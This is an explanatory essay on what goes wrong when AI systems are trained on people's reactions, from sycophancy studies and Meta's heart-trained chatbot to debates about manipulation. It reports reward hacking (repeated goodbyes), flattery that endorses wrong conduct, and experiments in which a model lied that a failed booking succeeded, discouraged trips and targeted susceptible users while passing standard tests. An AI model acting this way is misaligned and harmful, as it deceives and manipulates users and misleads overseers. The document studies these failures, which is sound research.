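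Suppose a user tells a chatbot that it was fine to read their sister's diary. Before training on rater preferences, the chatbot agrees in 20% of its replies and objects in the rest. Raters who compare the two kinds of reply choose agreement 60% of the time. A reward model that matches this rate exactly will score agreement ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than objection, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The chatbot will then agree 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. Training can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into near-constant agreement, even when the reward model is accurate.

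Shapira and colleagues also show that the size of the shift depends on how varied the original replies were. A chatbot that almost never agreed with such messages would have little agreement to amplify. But under strong pressure, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can increase agreement, even if agreeing replies score lower on average. In their experiments, differences in reward between agreeing and correcting replies were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every setup tested.

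Random errors also cause trouble. Suppose a chatbot drafts several equally good replies, and the reward model's scores are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of four drafts will be overrated by about 1.0 point on average, the highest of 100 by 2.5 points and the highest of 1,000 by 3.2. The errors average out to zero over all the drafts, but choosing the top score tends to favor drafts that were scored too high. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system raises its score in ways that do not serve the score's purpose.

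### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta tested a reward of this kind on live users of its Meta AI chatbot, who can press and hold on a reply to give it a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared hearts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They chose hearts because they were clearly positive, common enough to collect in bulk, and the best predictor of whether a new user would still be active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies that got a heart on someone's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying.

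Han and colleagues trained a classifier, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. The data came from a million de-identified conversations, which Meta used under its terms of service. The researchers included extra examples with hearts so that these made up 10% of the data. Training used the same cross-entropy loss as models of moral verdicts, with "heart" or "no heart" as the answer. Given one reply that got a heart and one that did not, the classifier scores the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts also correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tried each version on users.

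P[Love] was a good predictor, and Han and colleagues then used it as a reward for training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. Two other reward models, trained on expert annotators' choices, scored helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). The three trained versions differed only in the weight on P[Love], and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

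| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version's 28% increase is statistically solid but small in absolute terms. The rate rose from 0.1% to 0.128%, or about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The moderate version gained about 97 per million, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 187. The aggressive version therefore changed how the chatbot spoke to everyone, based on a reaction that very few replies get. Its tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

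Han and colleagues describe the aggressive version as 16% less helpful than the baseline. Scores like these have no natural zero, so the percentage means little. If the standard formula for converting score gaps into preference rates applies, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, a noticeable but not severe loss.

The chatbot's goodbyes are the clearest case of reward hacking. People often give a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The classifier correctly learned this pattern, and training then pushed the chatbot to say goodbye. In some conversations, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

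P[Love] had two further faults that matter more for moral learning. It was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. For example, when a chatbot rightly declines to help someone track a former partner, only the person it refused can give the reply a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to compensate.

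### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 25 April, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

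OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the added signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so it is unclear from this case how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

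The checks before release failed for a related reason. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI's other tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. If users' ratings favour flattery, a test based on those ratings will too, so the test could not catch an error it shared with the reward. OpenAI later accepted that it was responsible for interpreting feedback correctly, and promised to let testers' doubts block a release even when the metrics look good.

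### Flattery in personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots approve of what their users have done. They gave 3,027 requests for advice to 11 models released in 2025 or earlier. Among replies that took a clear position, people had endorsed the asker's conduct 39% of the time. The paper reports that the models did so 48% more than people. This is a difference in percentage points, as the chart reproduced by The Decoder shows, so the average model endorsed the user in roughly 87% of such replies. Individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human figure.

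Another test used 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed the act described in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how such replies affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot set to either affirm or disapprove of their conduct. Those whose conduct was affirmed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. The effects were two to three times as large in another experiment, where participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged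 to be in the wrong. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones.

Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% better. They trusted the affirming chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Believing that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not protect them from its influence, and a machine-like tone made no difference either. If flattery also makes people rate more generously later, a system trained on their ratings would be partly changing how they score it.

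The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore show the difference between the effects of affirming and disapproving replies, but not how much each kind influenced people. In the live study, nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have owed no apology. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem to the extent that Reddit's judgement was right.

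### How much of the flattery comes from approval

Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for that effect in three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. In the middle stage, a model learns to imitate example answers. In the next stage, preference training, it learns from choices between answers. After the imitation stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

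This is good evidence against blaming preference training for everything, but it doesn't rule out users' ratings as a cause, because these models learned from fixed collections of preferences rather than live ratings such as hearts or thumbs. Shapira and colleagues' formula also predicts an increase only where the people making the choices favour agreement, which they don't always do.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human choices between replies. The replies people preferred were only slightly more validating overall than the ones they rejected, and often the user deserved the validation. The datasets differed more when a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own questions, the preferred reply was the more validating one 23.4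 percentage points more often than it was the less validating one. In an Anthropic dataset whose crowdworkers imagined they had made the request, the margin was 3.4 points. In Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries compared replies for a project about diverse values, it was −2.3 points, a slight preference for the less validating reply.

The datasets contain different conversations, so this is a loose comparison. Still, the result is what one would expect if people like flattery mostly when it is about them, and it suggests that developers can reduce the bias by changing whom they ask and what they ask for.

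### From satisfaction to moral approval

Heart and thumbs ratings measure user satisfaction. Neither Meta nor OpenAI asked users whether a reply was morally right, so the goodbyes and the flattery do not show that training on moral judgments would fail in the same way. If a developer replaced the heart with the question "Was this advice morally right?", a user who felt hurt by the advice about the diary could still answer yes, and that answer would be useful.

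But the user would still be judging their own case. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the affirming chatbot higher on both integrity and competence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found something similar among users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In some conversations, users asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude gave firm verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account, calling them "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which they left such value judgements to Claude. Even the most common type of severe distortion that the researchers studied occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

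Asking impartial raters a moral question would remove the self-interest but not the amplification, because the formula works the same way whatever the score measures. Suppose raters are slightly more likely to call advice right when it contains a warm sentence about everyone's feelings. Training could then put such a sentence in almost every reply, whatever the advice, much as it did with goodbyes. Training can easily amplify moral language because models already produce it fluently.

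### Remedies

Meta and OpenAI both used several rewards at once. This works up to a point, since Meta's moderate version gained hearts with little loss of helpfulness and without the repetitive farewells. But the weights are hard to choose. Meta found an acceptable weight by training several versions and looking at the results, which works only when someone can recognise the damage. The rewards also have to apply to the same replies. Meta scored each reward on its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness and safety rewards could not penalise a needless goodbye on the prompts used for hearts. OpenAI also found that adding a reward can weaken one that was working.

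A constraint is stricter, because a gain in one score can't make up for a failure in another. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high, though they left this for future work. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for replies that agree with a false belief by just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. In the diary example, subtracting 0.41 would cancel the raters' bias and keep agreement at 20%. However, this method only prevents an increase, and the models that Yang and colleagues tested were already sycophantic before preference training. It also requires knowing which of the user's beliefs are false. A developer can look up whether a medical claim is false, but deciding whether "I was right to read the diary" is false requires the moral judgement that the system was supposed to learn.

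Waiting before asking for a reaction helps with harms that users come to notice. Sharma and colleagues found that some users sent messages Claude had drafted for them and then regretted it, and conversations with signs of such actions got far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. But where users had apparently come to believe something false, ratings stayed above average, presumably because the users hadn't found out. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should reduce flattery that people tire of. It would help the sister less, since the diary's reader may still be content a year later.

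A chatbot normally hears one side of a conflict, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Developers can rarely ask the sister for her reaction, and contacting her would reveal a private conversation. They can instead use outside annotators, who seem to like flattery less, or retell the story from her side. In one test, Yang and colleagues did this retelling with 1,591 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and counted a model as sycophantic if it found the narrator not at fault in both versions. The test needs no new human verdicts, but it can wrongly count a model as sycophantic when neither party has done anything wrong.

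Written principles can supply a standard that does not depend on who is pleased. Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers now often train models partly on examples generated from a written specification or constitution, but that human feedback still plays a central role. They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 replies barely changed the share that encouraged users to hand over their judgement. The reward model therefore did not share the bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it did not correct that bias either.

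Principles also need careful wording, because a developer can write a bias towards agreement into them without intending to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model, without mentioning flattery, to turn values such as "supportiveness" into instructions for an automated judge. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views, and those for "social harmony" favoured replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers then trained a small model on each of 20 such values, and on the opposite of each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the judge favoured the value and 36.9% when it favoured the opposite. The effect is modest, especially since the researchers had picked values likely to show it, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

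A written principle also has little effect if nobody tests whether models follow it. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when it released the April update. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since measured inappropriate agreement in 14 models, and the rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so a low rate is achievable. Every model got worse when its prompt included a short profile of the user, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A model that passes a test with anonymous questions may therefore still flatter a user it has information about.

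Developers can also overcorrect. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model made to resist users' influence can become less reliable if it also stops responding to good reasons. If the user adds that the sister had asked them to read the diary, the chatbot should change its answer, but a crude penalty on agreement would discourage this change too.

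## Whether a capable system would manufacture the reactions

Meta's chatbot got more heart reactions by saying goodbye. A more capable system might find other ways to get the reactions it is trained to seek, such as producing imitations of them or changing the people who react. Researchers have debated this possibility since Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to value human happiness.

### Hibbard's proposal

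In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) thought that laws like Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots would not control machines far more intelligent than people, because laws are ambiguous and such a machine could search them for loopholes. He proposed giving the machines values instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines learned into more powerful machines as fixed values, so that people's happiness reinforces a machine's behaviour and their unhappiness discourages it. The powerful machines would also learn to predict happiness so that they could plan for it.

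Hibbard recognised that a machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* added that machines should balance immediate gratification against long-term happiness, and warned that they could manipulate society in ways people would never understand. Hibbard expected recognising happiness to be fairly easy. Research on facial expressions makes that look optimistic, but the main objections to his proposal would hold even if he were right.

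### Smiles and smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked in a book chapter whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. The fuller argument in Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* runs roughly as follows:

1. The examples that engineers label "happy" fit many concepts, including "a happy person" and "anything shaped like a smile".
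2. The examples do not settle which concept the machine learns. That depends on how it generalises.
3. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Both concepts then lead to the same behaviour, so nobody sees a mistake to correct.
4. A powerful machine could make things that fit one concept and not the other, and smile shapes may be much easier to make than happy people.
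5. Therefore, a machine that behaved well throughout its training might later produce the signs of happiness without the happiness.

Training data can be consistent with many different rules. Suppose a machine describes each thing by three yes-or-no features: whether it has a smile shape, is human and is happy. There are eight combinations of these features, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them good or bad. If the training examples include only smiling happy people (good), unsmiling unhappy people (bad) and boats (bad), they determine three of the eight labels. Each of the other five could be good or bad, so 2⁵ = 32 rules fit the examples perfectly. One of these rules labels happy people as good, and another labels anything with a smile shape as good.

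In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that the smiley-face scenario contradicts itself because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. In an email to Yudkowsky that June, he added that a super-intelligent machine would recognise expressions more accurately than people do.

In his reply of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky accepted that the machine could tell a person from a picture, but denied that it would therefore classify them as Hibbard wanted. Someone who drinks diet cola may know that it contains no sugar, but if they only want something sweet, that gives them no reason to stop. Likewise, a machine that values smile shapes could know everything about the difference between a person and a picture without giving it any weight.

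Hibbard had already changed the design by then. In a 2004 version, the machine would keep learning what happiness is, and people's agreement would reinforce its definition. Yudkowsky thought the same problem remained, since a machine could manufacture things that resemble people agreeing. In an earlier email, he had argued that correction would come too late. A young machine could not make molecular smiley faces, so nobody would teach it that they don't count. By the time it could make them, vast numbers of tiny smiles would outweigh people's frowns.

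Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. Hibbard showed that a capable machine would have the information it needs to make the distinction, but not that its reward would depend on that distinction. Still, Yudkowsky's argument shows only that the machine could learn the wrong concept, not how likely this is, because the examples don't determine which concept it learns. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about happiness, which gives them more information about the concept than a set of labelled photographs would. That makes literal smiley faces less likely, but it doesn't address another problem raised in *Magical Categories*, which is that a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile could still force people to smile by wiring their faces into position.

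### Changing the person who reacts

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard withdrew the proposal for a different reason. By then he wanted machines to value people's "long-term life satisfaction", and he now accepted that such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He described this as a case of a general problem that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had identified. He had already reported Dewey's version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), in which machines alter their surroundings to score well without doing what their designers intended.

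The logic is simple. Let R(a, s) be a person's reaction to act a when the person is in state s, which includes what they believe, want and expect. Hibbard's early proposal treats s as fixed, so that the machine can raise R only by choosing a better act. But if the machine can also move the person from state s₀ to state s₁ at a cost c, it will do so whenever

the highest R(a, s₁) − c > the highest R(a, s₀).

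Suppose a hospital's scheduling system earns a reward from 0 to 1 for patients' satisfaction. It can also send patients messages that lower their expectations.

| | Patient's present expectations (s₀) | Lowered expectations (s₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough appointment | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Rushed appointment | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If sending the messages subtracts 0.1 from the system's score, lowering expectations gives 0.8, more than the 0.7 from a thorough appointment alone. Once expectations are low, the system has no reason to prefer thorough appointments to rushed ones. A more accurate satisfaction detector would not help, because the patients really are satisfied.

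The error Hibbard admitted is more serious than the one he denied, because the modified people could be happy by any measure, whereas smiley faces involve a badly learned concept of happiness. After his admission, Hibbard called the smiley-face argument "moot". He had abandoned the plan it criticized, but the argument still applies to any system that learns its values from labelled examples.

The formula also treats all influence alike. A doctor who explains that a treatment will hurt before it helps also changes the patient's state, which will probably improve the patient's reaction. A rule against influencing patients would forbid that explanation along with the manipulative messages.

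Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed judging outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another time. If the hospital judged every appointment by patients' original expectations, a rushed one would score 0.2 whatever messages they had received, so lowering their expectations would not raise the score. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. If a patient once feared a treatment out of ignorance and now understands it, this method would count the old fear and ignore the new understanding.

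### Experiments with simulated users

Nobody has tested a machine like the one Hibbard imagined, but smaller experiments show that training on people's reactions can teach a system to influence those reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement.

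One of the tasks closely resembles the hospital example. Users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the trained model began talking users out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather, which would make them less likely to mind having no ticket.

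In another test, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and to encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's, so those tests alone would not have revealed the problem. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data.

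Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the result suggests that a system can use moral language fluently while learning to exploit people.

These experiments mostly show a model finding people who are already susceptible, which is easier than making people susceptible. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Real people might also have rated the replies differently.

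Later work found that the result depends heavily on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models in three adapted versions of these tasks, with susceptible users making up half of the simulated population. They measured how much more harmfully each model behaved towards susceptible users than towards others. This gap shrank with model size when the models played a life coach (rank correlation −0.84), but grew with size when they gave advice as a general assistant (0.81) or answered political questions (0.72).

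Further tests suggested two reasons for the reversal. Larger models became more cautious when their instructions cast them as a therapist or stated that a user was vulnerable. But they were also better at noticing and exploiting subtle cues, such as a user writing as though seeking validation. Safety training appeared to provide the protection in the life-coach setting, since two mid-sized models without it behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models.

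The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, whereas Williams and colleagues trained on the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated of 160 conversations. A rare but highly rated harmful reply is more likely to enter the training data under Williams and colleagues' method. The largest model in the later study had 14 billion parameters, so neither study shows what would happen with today's leading models.

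Studies of real people support parts of this account. In *Power of Words* (2025), participants used chatbots designed to draw out private information. In one version of the experiment, they rated a chatbot that kept adapting its manipulative strategy as more trustworthy and satisfying than an ordinary one, so satisfaction ratings would have rewarded the manipulation. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that some effects of manipulative messages, especially those using authority or emotion, were still present a week later. Neither study trained a chatbot on its users' reactions, so the full loop remains untested in people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system in long contact with someone could gradually shift their preferences in commercially or politically useful directions while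 appearing to serve them.

### Why people don't usually cheat for approval

People also want others to react well to them, yet most don't constantly manipulate their friends. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, attributes this to the way human rewards work. In his account, a drive called Sympathy Reward makes other people's pleasure feel good and their suffering feel bad. Hibbard's machine would have had a similar drive. Byrnes thinks this drive alone would lead a powerful machine to force bliss on everyone, perhaps with drugs, and that a different drive restrains people.

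Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, calls this other drive Approval Reward. It is strongest when someone is with another person who seems pleased and the two are paying attention to each other. It also works when people imagine how a friend or someone they admire would see them, which Byrnes thinks happens thousands of times a day. As a result, people take pride in following norms even when they are alone.

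Byrnes contrasts Approval Reward with secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. The robot would learn to want to be noticed following them, and would not object to breaking them unobserved. Approval Reward differs because it responds to a person's thoughts and plans as well as to what other people see.

Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) gives the example of Alex and Hugh. Alex admires Hugh, and Hugh prizes honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines what Hugh would think of it now, and the imagined Hugh is appalled, so the plan feels bad before Alex has done anything. In the formula's terms, Alex scores the plan by Hugh's present state, s₀, and ignores the approval that a deceived Hugh would give later.

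This is a plausible description of pride, but the brain mechanism behind it is a hypothesis. Whether machines would have anything similar depends, according to Byrnes, on how developers build them:

- Language models imitate human writing, so they already show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces. Researchers disagree about whether it would last as the models become more powerful.
- Systems that learn mainly by reinforcement would lack the drive unless programmers wrote it into the reward, and nobody yet knows how to do that.
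- An idealised agent that only maximises a fixed measure of how good the world is has no obvious place for it.

Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to human-level general intelligence, so he expects the most powerful systems to lack Approval Reward by default. People who expect language models to keep improving have more reason for hope.

Copying the drive into a machine might not be enough. A reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay suggested that a machine could edit its own source of approval, which people cannot easily do. Another reader reported becoming markedly more selfish after replacing the imagined judge in their head with a fictional character they chose. Byrnes replied to the first reader that he had strong concerns of his own about whether the drive would work in a machine.

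Approval Reward also doesn't determine which norms a system takes pride in. A hospital assistant that admired the staff who shunned the nurse would be proud of keeping quiet about the doctor's lie.

### Choosing each act by an overseer's approval

Engineers could try to build Alex's way of deciding into a machine directly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents", which Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics, defines as agents that take the action the user would most approve of. The difference from Hibbard's machine lies in how approval enters the decision. Hibbard's machine treats a good reaction as a future event to bring about, by whatever means work. An approval-directed machine uses a prediction of the overseer's judgement to score each possible act before choosing one:

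choose the act a with the highest A(a, s₀).

Here A is the approval the overseer, in their present and unmanipulated state, would give the act after thinking about it. A hospital manager who understood the plan "Lower the patients' expectations, then rush their appointments" would give it a low score, even if every patient would later be content.

The overseer's reflection can be hypothetical. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* allows for an imagined overseer with powerful computers, many assistants, a very long time to think and the benefit of hindsight. The system could also help its overseer judge better, and one approval-directed system could oversee a more capable successor. Christiano expected approval-directed systems to capture most of the benefits of pursuing goals directly.

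Byrnes discusses two difficulties that the researcher Abram Demski raised in 2018. A capable machine would consider far more plans than a person could inspect, so it would need a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute might be wrong. The overseer may also be unable to understand the plans. A machine inventing a new technology may use concepts that no human has encountered, and a faithful imitation of a human judge could not judge them sensibly. Byrnes does not think Christiano's methods for extending the overseer's abilities would work well, and offers no complete alternative.

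The experiments with simulated users show why these difficulties matter. The models already received approval for individual replies, often immediately, but judging one act at a time did not prevent manipulation. The users who gave the ratings didn't know that the booking had failed, and some wanted encouragement that a careful overseer would have refused. The model that filtered the training data, a simple overseer, caught the lies about tickets but often missed the discouraging remarks about the trip, which look harmless unless one asks why the assistant is making them.

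## Privacy, consent and harm to the people recorded

Even if a system could learn sound moral evaluations from people's reactions and never tried to manipulate anyone, its developers could wrong people when collecting those reactions. Moral reactions are unusually revealing. What angers or disgusts someone can indicate their religion or politics, and the hospital would know who might report the lie if it had a recording of the nurse's anger at the lying doctor. Methods that preserve disagreement add to the risk because they require a record of who said what. The jury method, for example, predicts how each of 17,280 annotators would rate a comment, so it contains a rough profile of each person's views.

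### What people agreed to

Annotators at least know that someone is asking for their reactions. Mazeika and colleagues got an ethics board's approval for their video datasets, and their 400 annotators passed a qualification test and read instructions before rating any clips. Not every annotation project gets an ethics review. Talat and colleagues point out that collecting moral judgements can go beyond annotation and become research on human participants, and they cite New York University's guidance that asking for a person's opinion may count as such research.

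The people in the clips did not consent to being included. Students on the team scraped the videos from Reddit and Instagram, including from forums called PublicFreakout and HorriblyDepressing. The team relies on fair use, an exception in US copyright law that concerns the rights of the clip's owner. A person filmed crying by a stranger could still object.

Meta's users agreed to terms of service, and Han and colleagues report that an internal review board approved the heart-emoji study as posing "minimal risk". A user who pressed the heart probably meant to react to one reply, but a training example could include up to ten turns of the conversation. In 900,000 of the million conversations, the user had not given the reply a heart, and Meta used the absence of a heart as the label. Meta de-identified the conversations, which lowers the risk to users, but someone who knows a couple could still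 recognize them from ten turns about their failing marriage.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Facebook, as Meta was then called, had already faced this dispute over an experiment on 689,003 people. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how the company altered people's News Feeds for a week in January 2012. One group saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each time a person in these groups loaded the feed, each targeted post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software classified the posts, so the researchers read none of them.

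People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and more negative words, by 0.04 points. When negative posts were hidden instead, people used fewer negative words, by 0.07 points, and more positive words, by 0.06 points. The largest effect was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations. Word counts are also a rough measure of mood, since people may write less cheerfully when their friends seem to, without feeling any worse.

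A tiny average change doesn't rule out a larger, harmful effect on a few vulnerable people. Positive words made up about 5% of what a typical participant wrote, so an average fall of 0.1 percentage points could mean that everyone used slightly fewer of them or, though this is very unlikely, that one person in fifty stopped using them altogether.

People argued more fiercely about consent than about the effect. Kramer and colleagues wrote that all users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they signed up. Cornell University, where two of them had worked on the study, decided that its ethics programme did not cover the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

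The journal then published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, an editorial by its editor-in-chief, Verma. US rules for research on people generally call for informed consent and a chance to opt out. The journal requires researchers to follow these rules, but the rules did not bind Facebook as a private company. The editors stood by their decision to publish, but were concerned that Facebook's data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

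Accepting a general policy does not give someone the chance to refuse a test of whether Facebook can lower their mood. In Facebook's defence, an algorithm already decided which posts people saw, the company routinely tested changes to it, and the hidden posts remained on friends' own pages. Meta's later trial of the heart-trained chatbots raises the same consent problem, because it randomly assigned some users to the less helpful version.

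### Learning from distress

A system can learn what distresses people only if somebody is distressed. Suppose a hospital wants to compare two ways of announcing a diagnosis, one of which badly upsets 50% of patients and the other 40%. By the usual standards for a medical trial (a 5% significance level and 80% power), it needs about 385 patients in each group to detect the difference. The worse method will then badly upset about 38 more patients than the better one would have. Hospitals run trials like this when the result will spare many later patients, but they get consent and have a plan for stopping. A system that keeps experimenting after deployment would continue to distress people without their consent or a plan for stopping.

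Recording people who are already distressed avoids causing new distress, but a patient who has just heard a serious diagnosis is in a poor position to consider a consent form. A hospital could ask for consent before the appointment and again some weeks later, and delete the recording unless the patient agrees both times.

Watching upsetting clips can also harm annotators. Mazeika and colleagues collected an average of 13 ratings per clip, so about 13 people would watch each upsetting clip. They removed inappropriate videos using a nudity detector and a manual check of thumbnails, but a thumbnail may not show an injury that happens later in the clip. Their instructions required annotators to watch every clip in full and included no way to mark one as too upsetting.

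The annotators' pay was low. A task of 15 clips, averaging 14 seconds each, took three and a half minutes to watch and paid 35 cents. Even if answering took no time, an annotator would have earned about $6 an hour, less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The pleasantness tasks had 15 pairs of clips, so the same calculation gives about $3 an hour.

Content moderators see much worse material, and for longer. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health, though the settlement doesn't establish that it did. In 2023, *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers who labelled written descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, and that some described lasting distress. Replacing videos with written descriptions therefore doesn't remove the risk of distress.

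A developer can reduce the harm to annotators by warning them what a task contains, letting them skip items without losing pay, limiting their hours and paying for counselling. These measures cost money. Letting annotators skip items may also bias the data, because the people most upset by cruelty will be the most likely to skip it, and a model trained on the remaining ratings will underestimate how upsetting cruelty is.

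### Recorded, simulated and described events

Developers can often use acted recordings instead of staging a live event. In the trial with actors playing doctors, one hundred patients reacted to videos in which the doctor gave bad news. Recordings like these let researchers change one detail at a time, and actors can consent to being filmed. But the viewers were not hearing about their own cancer, so their ratings are better evidence of how a doctor comes across than of how a patient feels on hearing the news.

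Researchers can use simulated people when an experiment could harm real ones. Williams and colleagues used language models to play the users of a chatbot that encouraged harmful habits, and it would have been wrong to run the same experiment on people with addictions. A simulated user's reaction, however, is a prediction based on what a model has already learned about people. It can expose a flaw in a training method, but it isn't evidence of how people would react to something new.

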